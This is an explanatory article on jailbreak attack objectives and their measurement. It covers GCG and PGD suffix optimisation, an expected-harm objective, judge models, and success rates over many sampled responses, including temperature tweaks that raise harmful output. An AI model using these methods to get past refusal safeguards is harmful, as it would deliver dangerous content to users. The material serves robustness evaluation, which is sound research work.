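# Attack objectives that optimise the expected harmfulness of sampled language model responses

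## How a prompt produces a distribution of responses, and how attacks are scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and a separate rule then picks the response that the user sees. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful content. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to produce the content anyway. People write many jailbreaks by hand, but an algorithm can also find them by repeatedly editing the prompt to raise a numerical score, called the attack objective. Researchers build these attacks mainly to measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests under attack, so a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is.

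Since 2023, most attack algorithms have maximised the probability that the model's response opens with one fixed phrase, and most evaluations have then scored a single response generated without randomness. Users of a deployed model, however, usually get a response drawn at random from a distribution of possible responses. Work from 2025, including two papers from the Technical University of Munich, bases the attack objective on that distribution, chiefly by maximising the average harmfulness of the responses that a prompt produces.

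### From a prompt to a response distribution

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each position it computes one score per token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ to a prompt $x$ is then a product over positions:

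$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. In a chat product, $x$ includes the user's words plus the system prompt and formatting that the developer adds around them.

The full distribution is too large to write down, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. However, it takes little compute to calculate the probability of a given response or to sample a response from the distribution. Every method for attacking the distribution relies on these two operations.

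To draw a response, the program picks the first token according to its probability, appends it to the text, computes the probabilities for the second token, and so on until it draws a stop marker. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that this token-by-token procedure yields an exact sample from the distribution over whole responses. In practice the program usually adjusts the probabilities before each draw. The commonest adjustment is temperature, a positive number $T$ that divides the logits $z$:

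$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u / T)}$$

At $T = 1$, tokens are sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most probable tokens, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable token. Greedy decoding corresponds to this limit. It picks the most probable token at every step, so it returns the same response each time, called the greedy response. Deployed systems commonly also discard the least probable tokens before sampling. The response distribution therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the decoding rule.

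### The greedy response and the rest of the distribution

Suppose a model answers a harmful request in two tokens. The first is "Sorry" with probability 0.6 or "Well" with probability 0.4. Three tokens can follow "Sorry", and all of them produce refusals. Two can follow "Well", and the more likely one produces a response that complies with the request.

| First token | Ending | Probability of the whole response | Content |
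|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry (0.6) | A (0.40) | 0.24 | refusal |
| Sorry (0.6) | B (0.35) | 0.21 | refusal |
| Sorry (0.6) | C (0.25) | 0.15 | refusal |
| Well (0.4) | D (0.90) | 0.36 | compliance |
| Well (0.4) | E (0.10) | 0.04 | refusal |

Greedy decoding picks "Sorry", then ending A, and returns a refusal whose probability is 0.24. The most probable whole response is the compliant one, at 0.36. Greedy decoding misses it because it picks the first token without considering what can follow, and picking the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable response.

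The greedy response is also a minority outcome. At temperature 1, on average 76 of every 100 samples differ from it, and 36 of every 100 comply with the request. The harm probability, $p(x)$, is the chance that one sampled response is harmful, so here $p(x) = 0.36$. It depends on the decoding rule, so a harm probability quoted without one has no definite meaning. In this example it is zero under greedy decoding, 0.30 at temperature 0.5 and 0.34 at temperature 2, so raising the temperature does not always raise it.

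Sampling is even less likely to produce the greedy response when responses are longer. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, a sample would match the greedy response about once in 38,000 draws. Aboulalaâ compares this to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, yet long sequences nearly always contain close to 10% tails.

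A greedy response can still be representative even if its exact wording is rarely sampled. If nearly every sample is a refusal in slightly different words, for example, a greedy refusal represents them well. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, treat the greedy response as often, but not always, a good proxy for a model's average behaviour. It is a poor proxy in cases like the table above, where the greedy response is a refusal but a good part of the distribution is compliant, or the reverse.

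### The target-string objective and its optimisers

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, set the pattern that most later optimised attacks follow. They leave the user's harmful request intact, append a stretch of tokens that the algorithm may change freely, and search for the version that makes one particular opening most probable. The opening, $y^{*}$, agrees to the request and restates it. With $\Phi(x)$ for the set of permitted edits of the prompt, the target-string objective is

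$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in \Phi(x)} \; \log P(y^{*} \mid \tilde{x})$$

Many papers call it the affirmative objective. The reasoning is that a response that begins by agreeing to a request will probably go on to fulfil it.

Zou and colleagues considered other targets. Specifying a complete harmful answer would tie the attack to a single request and to one text, when many others would serve and some would be more likely under the model. Specifying only the first token risks finding a prompt that makes the model disregard the request. For example, an instruction to tell a joke instead would also raise the probability of "Sure". Their compromise, $y^{*}$, is also easy to compute with. Because its tokens are known in advance, one pass through the model gives the objective's value and its gradient, with no need to generate or assess a response. However, a probable opening does not guarantee a harmful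 continuation, a weakness that objectives based on expected harm address.

Two optimisers recur in this literature, and both need white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from the same 2023 paper, changes one token at a time. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements likely to improve the objective, evaluates a random selection of them exactly, keeps the best, and repeats. ("Greedy" refers to this search over prompts, not to greedy decoding.) Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an older method from image recognition, which *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) adapted to text. Each position in the prompt holds a weighted blend of tokens, so that ordinary gradient steps apply. After each step, PGD projects the weights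 back to non-negative values that sum to one, and a further projection pushes each blend towards only a few tokens. It then takes the token with the largest weight at each position to recover real text, and keeps the best real prompt found so far. On models of about seven billion parameters, it matched GCG with up to ten times less compute.

Both optimisers can use any objective for which they can obtain a gradient, with or without a target string. Researchers can therefore change the objective, keep the search procedure largely the same, and attribute much of the difference in results to the objective.

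The need for white-box access also limits how far these results apply to commercial systems, whose developers keep the parameters private. Some prompts optimised on open models do work on commercial ones, however. Zou and colleagues tested such prompts on commercial models in 2023 and found success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude.

### Judges and thresholds

Scoring an attack requires deciding whether the response is harmful. Early work searched the response for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if none appeared. Later work mostly uses a judge, a model that reads the response $y$ and returns a harm score $h(y)$ between 0 and 1. The REINFORCE paper by Geisler and colleagues and *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) both count $h(y) > 0.5$ as a success.

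Two benchmarks supply most of the requests and judges in these studies. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides 510 harmful behaviours, 200 of them self-contained "standard" text requests, and a judge trained from the Llama 2 13B model. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) provides 313 forbidden prompts and a judge that grades how much useful information a response gives. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that HarmBench's judge has agreement levels comparable to GPT-4's.

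The two judges measure different things. HarmBench counts a response as successful if the model exhibited the behaviour or clearly tried to, so malicious code that fails to run still counts. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to separate a model's safety from its competence. StrongREJECT deliberately combines the two:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

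Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms are five-point ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. A response rated four for specificity (0.75) and three for convincingness (0.5) scores 0.625 and passes the threshold, while one rated three for both scores exactly 0.5 and fails. If a model complies with a request but writes broken code, its response could easily pass the first judge and fail the second.

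The effect of the threshold also depends on the judge. HarmBench's judge answers yes or no, and Geisler and colleagues turn that into a continuous score by comparing the probability of "yes" with that of the most likely alternative. Nearly all of these scores are close to 0 or 1, so any threshold well inside that range gives much the same verdicts. StrongREJECT scores are more spread out, and Beyer and colleagues found three rough clusters in them: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would therefore count the middle cluster as successful attacks.

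Refusal-phrase matching is much less accurate than either judge. Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 responses and found that phrase matching overstated harm by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale. The HarmBench judge and the main version of the StrongREJECT judge were each within about 0.01 of the human average, with typical errors on a single response of 0.09 for HarmBench and 0.08 for StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT's developers ran this comparison on their own prompts, so its small lead over HarmBench deserves little weight, but this doesn't explain the much larger gap between both judges and phrase matching.

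In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the measured success rate depended heavily on the scoring method. For GCG attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, phrase matching gave a success rate of 93.3%, while GPT-4o as judge gave 62.6%. On the somewhat larger LLaMA-3.2-1B, the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. These runs had no human labels, so on their own they don't show which method is more accurate, but the human ratings from Souly and colleagues make the lower figures more believable.

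Judges can also score responses incorrectly. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate judges on difficult cases, such as responses that refuse at first and then comply, or harmful text that answers a different request, and many judges already in use failed. They also warn against evaluating an attack on the metric it optimised, since the search may exploit the judge's mistakes. This risk applies to objectives built from harm scores, but not to the target-string objective, which doesn't use a judge.

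### The usual protocol

HarmBench fixed the procedure that most later papers follow. An attack produces an optimised prompt for each harmful request, the target model generates one greedy response to each prompt, and the judge labels each response. With $g(x_i)$ for the greedy response to the $i$-th of $N$ optimised prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, h(g(x_i)) > 0.5 \,\right]$$

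where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Response length needs fixing as well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of generated tokens could change success rates by up to 30% under the older phrase-matching metrics, and they settled on 512 tokens. Geisler and colleagues put that limit into the name of the metric and report "ASR@512", whereas Beyer and colleagues use the same position for a number of samples. The two labels look alike and measure unrelated things.

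Mazeika and colleagues say they use greedy decoding for efficiency, and one deterministic response per prompt does take little compute to generate and is easy to reproduce. However, the formula averages yes-or-no verdicts on just one response from each prompt's distribution. It scores the attack on the two-token model above as a failure, though more than a third of sampled responses comply and a user who can ask repeatedly is even more likely to get one that does.

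## Greedy success, single-sample success and success within many samples

Published attack success rates are based on different numbers of responses. Beyer and colleagues tabulated these numbers for well-known attacks. GCG's usual protocol scores one response per request. PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, gets up to 90 tries, and Best-of-N, which sends randomly altered copies of a request until one works, gets up to 10,000. Researchers report all three results as an "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to ranking two medical treatments by comparing the two-year survival rate of one with the three-year rate of the other. Even if both figures are accurate, they don't show which treatment is better.

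### Definitions

Suppose an attack produces one prompt $x_i$ for each of $N$ harmful requests. Greedy success is the rate from the usual protocol, the share of prompts whose greedy response the judge scores as harmful. The sampled rates all depend on the harm probabilities $p(x_i)$. The simplest, ASR@1, is their average:

$$\text{ASR@}1 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i)$$

This is the share of requests on which someone who draws a single response should expect to succeed.

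Now let the attacker draw $n$ responses to the same prompt, starting a new conversation each time so that the draws are independent. One draw is harmless with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ are harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore $1-(1-p)^n$. By the same reasoning, $k$ draws are all harmful with probability $p^k$. Averaging over requests gives the expected values of the two remaining rates:

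$$\text{ASR@}n = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ 1 - (1-p(x_i))^n \right], \qquad \text{All-of-}k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i)^k$$

The probability that at least one sampled response is harmful and the probability that all of them are harmful both equal ASR@1 when $n$ or $k$ is 1, but the difference between them grows quickly with more samples. In the two-token model of the previous section, where $p$ is 0.36, five draws contain at least one harmful response with probability 0.89, and all five are harmful with probability 0.006.

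Small probabilities grow in the same way. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance of success per attempt, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts although no single attempt is more effective. Reaching a 50% chance of success takes roughly $0.69/p$ draws. Softmax gives every token some probability, so unless the decoding rule discards unlikely tokens, $p(x)$ is above zero for every prompt and ASR@n approaches 1 as $n$ grows. A high ASR@n is therefore uninformative unless $n$ is known.

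To estimate ASR@n, a researcher could draw $n$ responses per request and check whether any is harmful. It is more economical to store a larger number $M$, count the harmful ones, $c$, and compute the share of all possible groups of $n$ that contain at least one:

$$1 - \binom{M-c}{n} \Big/ \binom{M}{n}$$

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this estimate is unbiased and has no more variance than the result from a single group of $n$ responses. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of Best-of-N attacks, uses the same formula for jailbreaks. Substituting $c/M$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^n$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. With 2 harmful responses among 100 and $n = 50$, this substitution gives 0.64, while the unbiased formula gives 0.75.

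These calculations require draws that can differ. In one arm of an experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*, each behaviour had a single fixed prompt and the target model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the hundred attempts differed only through small numerical effects of the server processing several requests together. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends reporting distinct responses as a share of all draws, which was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments.

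Commercial systems can have the opposite problem, because their greedy decoding may not be fully repeatable. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two of Anthropic's models at temperature 0. The responses matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 but in only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a model like Sonnet 4.6, "greedy success" measured through the provider's interface is therefore partly random.

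### Why the average harm probability does not fix ASR@n

Two attacks with the same ASR@1 can have very different success rates over 50 draws. If every request has a harm probability of 0.1, ASR@50 is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 0.995. If instead a tenth of the requests have a harm probability of 1 and the rest have 0, further draws change nothing, and ASR@50 is 0.10. Most real sets of requests fall between these extremes.

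A beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, can describe such intermediate cases. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that harm probabilities follow one with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They derive

$$1 - \text{ASR@}n = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(\beta+n)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+n)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)} \, n^{-\alpha}$$

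where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, and the approximation holds for large $n$. The average harm probability is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, but the share of requests that survive $n$ draws shrinks at a rate set by $\alpha$ alone. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a harm probability close to zero, and these hold out for a long time. The table applies the formulas to four cases that all have an average of 0.1.

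| Harm probabilities across requests | ASR@1 | ASR@50 | All-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every request | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.00001 |
| Beta distribution, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=9$ | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.0005 |
| Beta distribution, $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=0.9$ | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.024 |
| 1 for a tenth of requests, 0 for the rest | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The more evenly the harm probability is spread across requests, the higher ASR@n is and the lower all-of-k success is. This follows from the shape of the two functions. $1-(1-p)^n$ is concave in $p$, so by Jensen's inequality its average is greatest when all requests share the same $p$. $p^k$ is convex, so its average is then smallest. For an average harm probability $m$, this gives the limits

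$$m \le \text{ASR@}n \le 1-(1-m)^n, \qquad m^k \le \text{All-of-}k \le m$$

Greedy decoding is a special case in which every harm probability is either 0 or 1, so repeating a request does not change greedy success. If sampling keeps the average harm probability the same but gives many requests a probability between 0 and 1, ASR@1 will match greedy success while ASR@n rises far above it. The experiments fit this pattern fairly well.

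### Single samples compared with greedy responses

Two papers by overlapping teams at the Technical University of Munich seem to conflict on whether a sampled response is more harmful than a greedy one. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) sampled 1,024 responses per request, using unmodified requests from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, and scored the responses with HarmBench's judge. They report that the average sampled response scored well above the greedy one on all three models they tested (Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B).

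Across all their experiments, Beyer and colleagues found that greedy responses succeeded slightly more often than single samples (16.43% against 14.07% of cases). The p-value was 0.063, so the difference may be due to chance. The result does not support the view that single samples are more harmful in general.

Several differences between the studies could be responsible. Scholten and colleagues averaged harm scores, whereas Beyer and colleagues counted the scores above 0.5. This probably matters little, because the HarmBench judge's scores are nearly binary, so the two measures are almost equal. The attacks are a more plausible cause. Beyer and colleagues mostly used optimised prompts, and an attack that makes a compliant opening the most likely one could favour the greedy response. However, even with unmodified requests, they found higher success for greedy responses than for single samples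 at temperature 0.7: 16% against 12% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 8% against 7% for Gemma 3 1B.

The models and decoding rules also differ. Scholten and colleagues used models with comparatively light safety training and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Beyer and colleagues sampled from all tokens at temperature 0.7, and two of their four models had extra defences. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so their effect is unknown.

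The choice of requests probably explains more than any of this. Scholten and colleagues compared average and greedy scores for a single request per model. For the full set, they plotted an upper confidence bound on the harm probability rather than the average score. If the greedy response to a request is a clear refusal, its score is close to zero and the average over samples can hardly be lower. If the greedy response is fully harmful, the average can hardly be higher. A comparison over a whole set includes both kinds of request, so the differences between average and greedy scores can cancel out.

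A made-up example shows how this could produce the result from Beyer and colleagues. Suppose prompts with a harmful greedy response yield harm in 60% of samples, and the remaining prompts yield harm in 5%. With 16.43% of prompts in the first group, overall single-sample success is about 14%, close to the observed figure. Yet for most prompts in this example, the greedy response is a refusal and the average harmfulness of the samples is higher, as in the cases that Scholten and colleagues chose to plot.

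Scholten and colleagues also found averages that agree with greedy decoding when they tested methods for unlearning, which means training a model to forget specified information. For two of the methods, the sampled answers contained as much information on average as the greedy answer, but individual answers varied considerably.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed something similar for jailbreaks when they varied the temperature on 100 harmful prompts. The average success rate of a single sample stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. Together, these results suggest that the greedy response is often an adequate guide to average harmfulness over a set of requests, but a poor guide to any particular request or to what happens when someone asks repeatedly.

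### Success within many samples, and changes in ranking

The gap between one draw and many is much larger than the gap between greedy and sampled responses. For GCG prompts against Llama 2 7B DA, a version of Llama 2 with extra training to return to refusing after a compliant opening, Beyer and colleagues report a success rate of 0.06 at $n=1$ and 0.37 at $n=50$. The two less defended models in their study also changed places under GCG:

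| Attack | Gemma 3 1B, n=1 | Llama 3.1 8B, n=1 | Gemma 3 1B, n=50 | Llama 3.1 8B, n=50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| AutoDAN | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BEAST | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| PAIR | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

(REINFORCE-GCG runs GCG's search with the expected-harm objective in place of a target string. AutoDAN improves handwritten jailbreak templates with a genetic algorithm, and BEAST builds a suffix by searching over likely continuations.)

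Under GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama on one draw but less safe on 50. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma producing rare but severely harmful responses more often. Successful attacks on Llama are concentrated in fewer requests. This is clearest in the REINFORCE-GCG row, where the models tie at 0.37 on one draw but differ by 16 points on 50.

The size of the reversal is less certain than its mechanism. It appears under only one of the five attacks, and the study used 100 requests, so gaps of seven and eight points could easily come from the choice of requests. The reversal remains after the team's correction for judge errors, which gives 0.20 against 0.25 at $n=1$ and 0.70 against 0.62 at $n=50$. The $n=1$ column is also ambiguous, because an appendix to the paper treats it as the greedy baseline. This probably has little effect on the comparison, since greedy and single-sample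 success were close overall.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking of attacks by changing the number of attempts. On Vicuna 7B, an iterative rewriting attack initially led DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fiction, by 32 percentage points, but rewriting had up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception had one. When both attacks were allowed at most five, DeepInception led by 50 points. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of responses alone. Still, the original comparison gave little evidence about which attack was better per attempt.

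The same study sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B at temperature 0.8. With one response per request, the stricter of its judges, a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions, found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests. These results are compatible. By the upper limit given earlier, an ASR@100 of 0.5 requires an average harm probability of at least 0.7%. If every request had that probability, a single pass over all 50 would still have about a 71% chance of finding no successes. The true ASR@100 may be lower than half, because some of the 100 responses were incoherent or off-topic, and taking the best of many gives a judge more chances to count a harmless response as a success.

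### Temperature and discarded tokens

Decoding settings can work as an attack in their own right. Huang and colleagues showed this in 2023, in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, by eliciting harmful responses through changes to the settings, without combining this with optimised prompts. Beyer and colleagues later measured how the effect of temperature depends on the number of draws, again without any attack on the prompt:

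| Model | Temperature | n=1 | n=10 | n=100 | n=1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 0.08 | | | |
| | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.16 | | | |
| | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 0 | 0.01 | | | |
| | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
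| Llama 2 7B DA | 0 | 0.00 | | | |
| | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

(Circuit Breakers is a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The cells for repeated greedy draws are empty because such draws should all be the same.)

With a single sample, temperature makes almost no difference to success, although greedy decoding does slightly better on the two undefended models. Within 1,000 samples, success at temperature 1.0 is ten points higher than at 0.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and six points higher for Gemma. A higher temperature seems to let the attack succeed on more requests without making the average response more harmful. In a wider test on Llama 3.1 8B, however, success within 1,000 samples peaked near temperature 1.0 and fell sharply at higher temperatures as responses became incoherent.

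This helps to explain why Monteuuis and colleagues call the target model's temperature unimportant when they evaluate jailbreaks. Changing it from 0 to 1 moved their success rates by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. However, their rates don't measure success within many samples, which is what temperature mainly affects in the table above.

Temperature changes how often a model picks unlikely tokens, while top-p sampling removes some of them entirely. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level $p$ (unrelated to the harm probability, also written $p$). Reisizadeh and colleagues varied both settings in an unlearning experiment on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictitious authors that a model first learns and then has to forget. The forgotten facts hardly reappeared with top-p at 0.2, even at temperature 1.0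 and with many draws, but they did reappear with top-p at 1.0, even at temperature 0.2. If a forgotten fact or a harmful answer can only follow an opening that top-p discards, drawing more samples will never produce it.

For jailbreaks, this implies that ASR@n can level off below 1 under top-p sampling, whereas under the beta model it always reaches 1 eventually. A measurement without top-p may therefore overstate the risk from a product that uses it. That would be a reason to test with the product's sampling settings, though users of open models can choose their own.

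### Repeated sampling after unlearning

Reisizadeh and colleagues designed their metric, leak@k, for the same problem in unlearning. A model may appear to have forgotten something when decoded greedily and still reveal it in one of many samples. The metric is the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ draws:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[ \max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j \right]$$

where $S_j$ measures how far answer $j$ gives away the forgotten information. With scores of 0 or 1 only, its average over questions has the same form as ASR@n, with "reveals the fact" in place of "harmful". (The letter $k$ here counts draws of which one has to succeed, as $n$ does in ASR@n, and has nothing to do with all-of-k success.)

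On TOFU, with Llama 3.2 1B and all tokens available for sampling, a common unlearning method called negative preference optimisation had a leak@k of 0.206 for one draw and 0.745 for 128. The score of a model retrained without the facts in question also rose, from 0.169 to 0.622. The retrained model had never learned those facts, so its score must come from correct guesses and from answers that the metric scores too highly. The same sources probably account for much of the unlearned model's score, so that score alone isn't enough to show that the method merely hides most of the information.

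Jailbreak studies rarely have such a control, although the same problem arises when a judge scores hundreds of responses and a single flagged response counts as a success. A rise in ASR@n would be easier to interpret alongside the ASR@n of a model known to be unable to give harmful answers.

Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the ranking of unlearning methods almost always stayed the same as the number of draws grew. In one exception among their results, LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO on a single draw (0.049 against 0.109) but more over 128 draws (0.602 against 0.552). Rankings of unlearning methods can therefore change too, for the same reason that the ranking of Gemma and Llama does.

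### Which rate answers which question

The right rate depends on who is asking and how often.

| Question | Suitable rate |
|---|---|
| Will a single attempt succeed? | ASR@1, or greedy success if the product decodes greedily |
| Will someone who keeps trying get a harmful response? | ASR@n, with n set to the tries available |
| Will a prompt work every time it is reused? | All-of-k success |
| How many harmful responses will ordinary users receive? | Average harm probability over real traffic, times the number of requests |

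ASR@n suits a persistent attacker, who needs only one usable response and can discard the rest. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that evaluations report cumulative failure over repeated requests, and that comparisons between attacks give each attack the same number of responses. A curve over several values of $n$ is more useful than a single value because readers can choose the $n$ that matches the attacker they have in mind.

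All-of-k success suits a prompt that circulates among many people, or an automated process that stops working if the model refuses at any step. As $k$ grows, it falls to the share of requests with a harm probability of exactly 1. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that a prompt that works reliably is more dangerous than one that works once by luck. However, their experiments mostly measure the judge's consistency rather than how reliably the target model complies. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the drop vanished when they ran the judge at temperature 0.

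For a company with many ordinary users, the expected number of harmful responses is the sum of the harm probabilities of all the requests it receives. If the average probability is one in 10,000, a million requests will produce about 100 harmful responses, whether the risk is concentrated in a few requests or spread across all of them. The average has to reflect real traffic. Benchmarks consist entirely of openly harmful requests, which are presumably a small part of what ordinary users ask, so multiplying a benchmark's ASR@1 by a product's total traffic would greatly overestimate the number of harmful responses.

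### Objections to counting many attempts

Providers limit how many requests a user can send, which caps $n$, and a success rate over 1,000 draws may well be irrelevant to a closely monitored product. ASR@n is still relevant at smaller $n$ because much of the increase comes early. For unmodified requests to Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.7, success rose from 0.12 on one draw to 0.31 on ten, and a limit strict enough to stop ten attempts would also interfere with ordinary use. Nobody can enforce a limit on models whose parameters are public.

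Account bans are a stronger objection, because they respond to the attack itself. Suppose that after each failed attempt the provider closes the account with probability $b$, and that the attacker otherwise continues until success. The chance of succeeding before a ban is then

$$\frac{p}{p + b - pb}$$

With a harm probability of 1% per attempt and a 5% chance of a ban after each failure, the attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, the same attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. Monitoring can thus protect a model that sometimes complies, but ASR@n does not measure this protection. The protection is weaker if the attacker can open new accounts, and it depends on the provider noticing failed attempts. ASR@n is best read as a property of the model and its decoding rule, to be combined with an estimate of how many attempts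 the rest of the system allows.

The attacker also has to recognise a success. ASR@n counts a request as broken if the evaluator's judge finds at least one harmful response among $n$, which assumes that the attacker would pick out the same one. An attacker who picks at random does no better than ASR@1. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this assumption by having a separate scoring model choose the best response before the judge assessed it, and compared the result with letting the judge do both. The rate can never be lower when the judge does both, because the judge will find any response that it would count as a success.

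How much this matters depends on the request. Refusals are easy to discard, and anyone can check whether a program runs or whether a message is abusive. But a novice who asks for a dangerous technical procedure may be unable to tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, and more samples will produce more of both. In such cases ASR@n overstates what the novice gains, though it is more accurate for an expert or for a novice with access to a competent judge model.

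## Expected harmfulness as an attack objective

A harm probability can guide the search for a prompt as well as score the prompt afterwards. Geisler and colleagues build their attack on this idea. Among the permitted edits of a request, they look for the one whose sampled responses have the highest average harm score. In the notation of the target-string objective, the expected-harm objective is

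$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in \Phi(x)} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})} \left[ h(y) \right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability under the model. The formula contains no preferred wording, so any harmful response counts, in whatever style the model tends to write. The judge compares each response with the original request and not with the edited prompt, so a prompt should gain nothing by steering the model to a different topic. Other scores can take the place of $h$. Geisler and colleagues suggest factual errors or the leaking of supposedly unlearned information.

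### When the average score is a probability

Suppose the judge's score is the probability that a response is harmful, $h(y) = P(\text{harmful} \mid y)$. The law of total probability then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ h(y) \right] = \sum_y P(\text{harmful} \mid y) \, P(y \mid \tilde{x}) = P(\text{harmful} \mid \tilde{x})$$

which is the harm probability $p(\tilde{x})$. If a model gives three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge scores them 0, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.21. About 21 of every 100 samples should be harmful.

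This step requires a calibrated judge. Of the responses it scores 0.7, 70% must be harmful by some agreed standard, usually human labels, and the proportion must likewise match the score at every other value. The judge can be wrong about individual responses as long as its errors average out at each score over the responses a given prompt produces. Each edit to the prompt changes those responses, so a judge calibrated on ordinary text may not be calibrated on the responses the search finds.

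Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured how well calibrated several judges are. They grouped verdicts by the judge's confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts, and averaged the gaps. For the HarmBench judge based on Llama 2 13B, which Geisler and colleagues use with GCG, this error was 15.1% on HarmBench's own responses and 52.5% on the WildGuardMix safety dataset. The higher figure probably exaggerates the problem for jailbreaks, because WildGuardMix also includes harmless requests, and a judge that looks for the requested behaviour may flag helpful answers to them. The error also ranged from 6.4% to 26.7% across responses from ten different models, so harm probabilities are hard to compare between target models.

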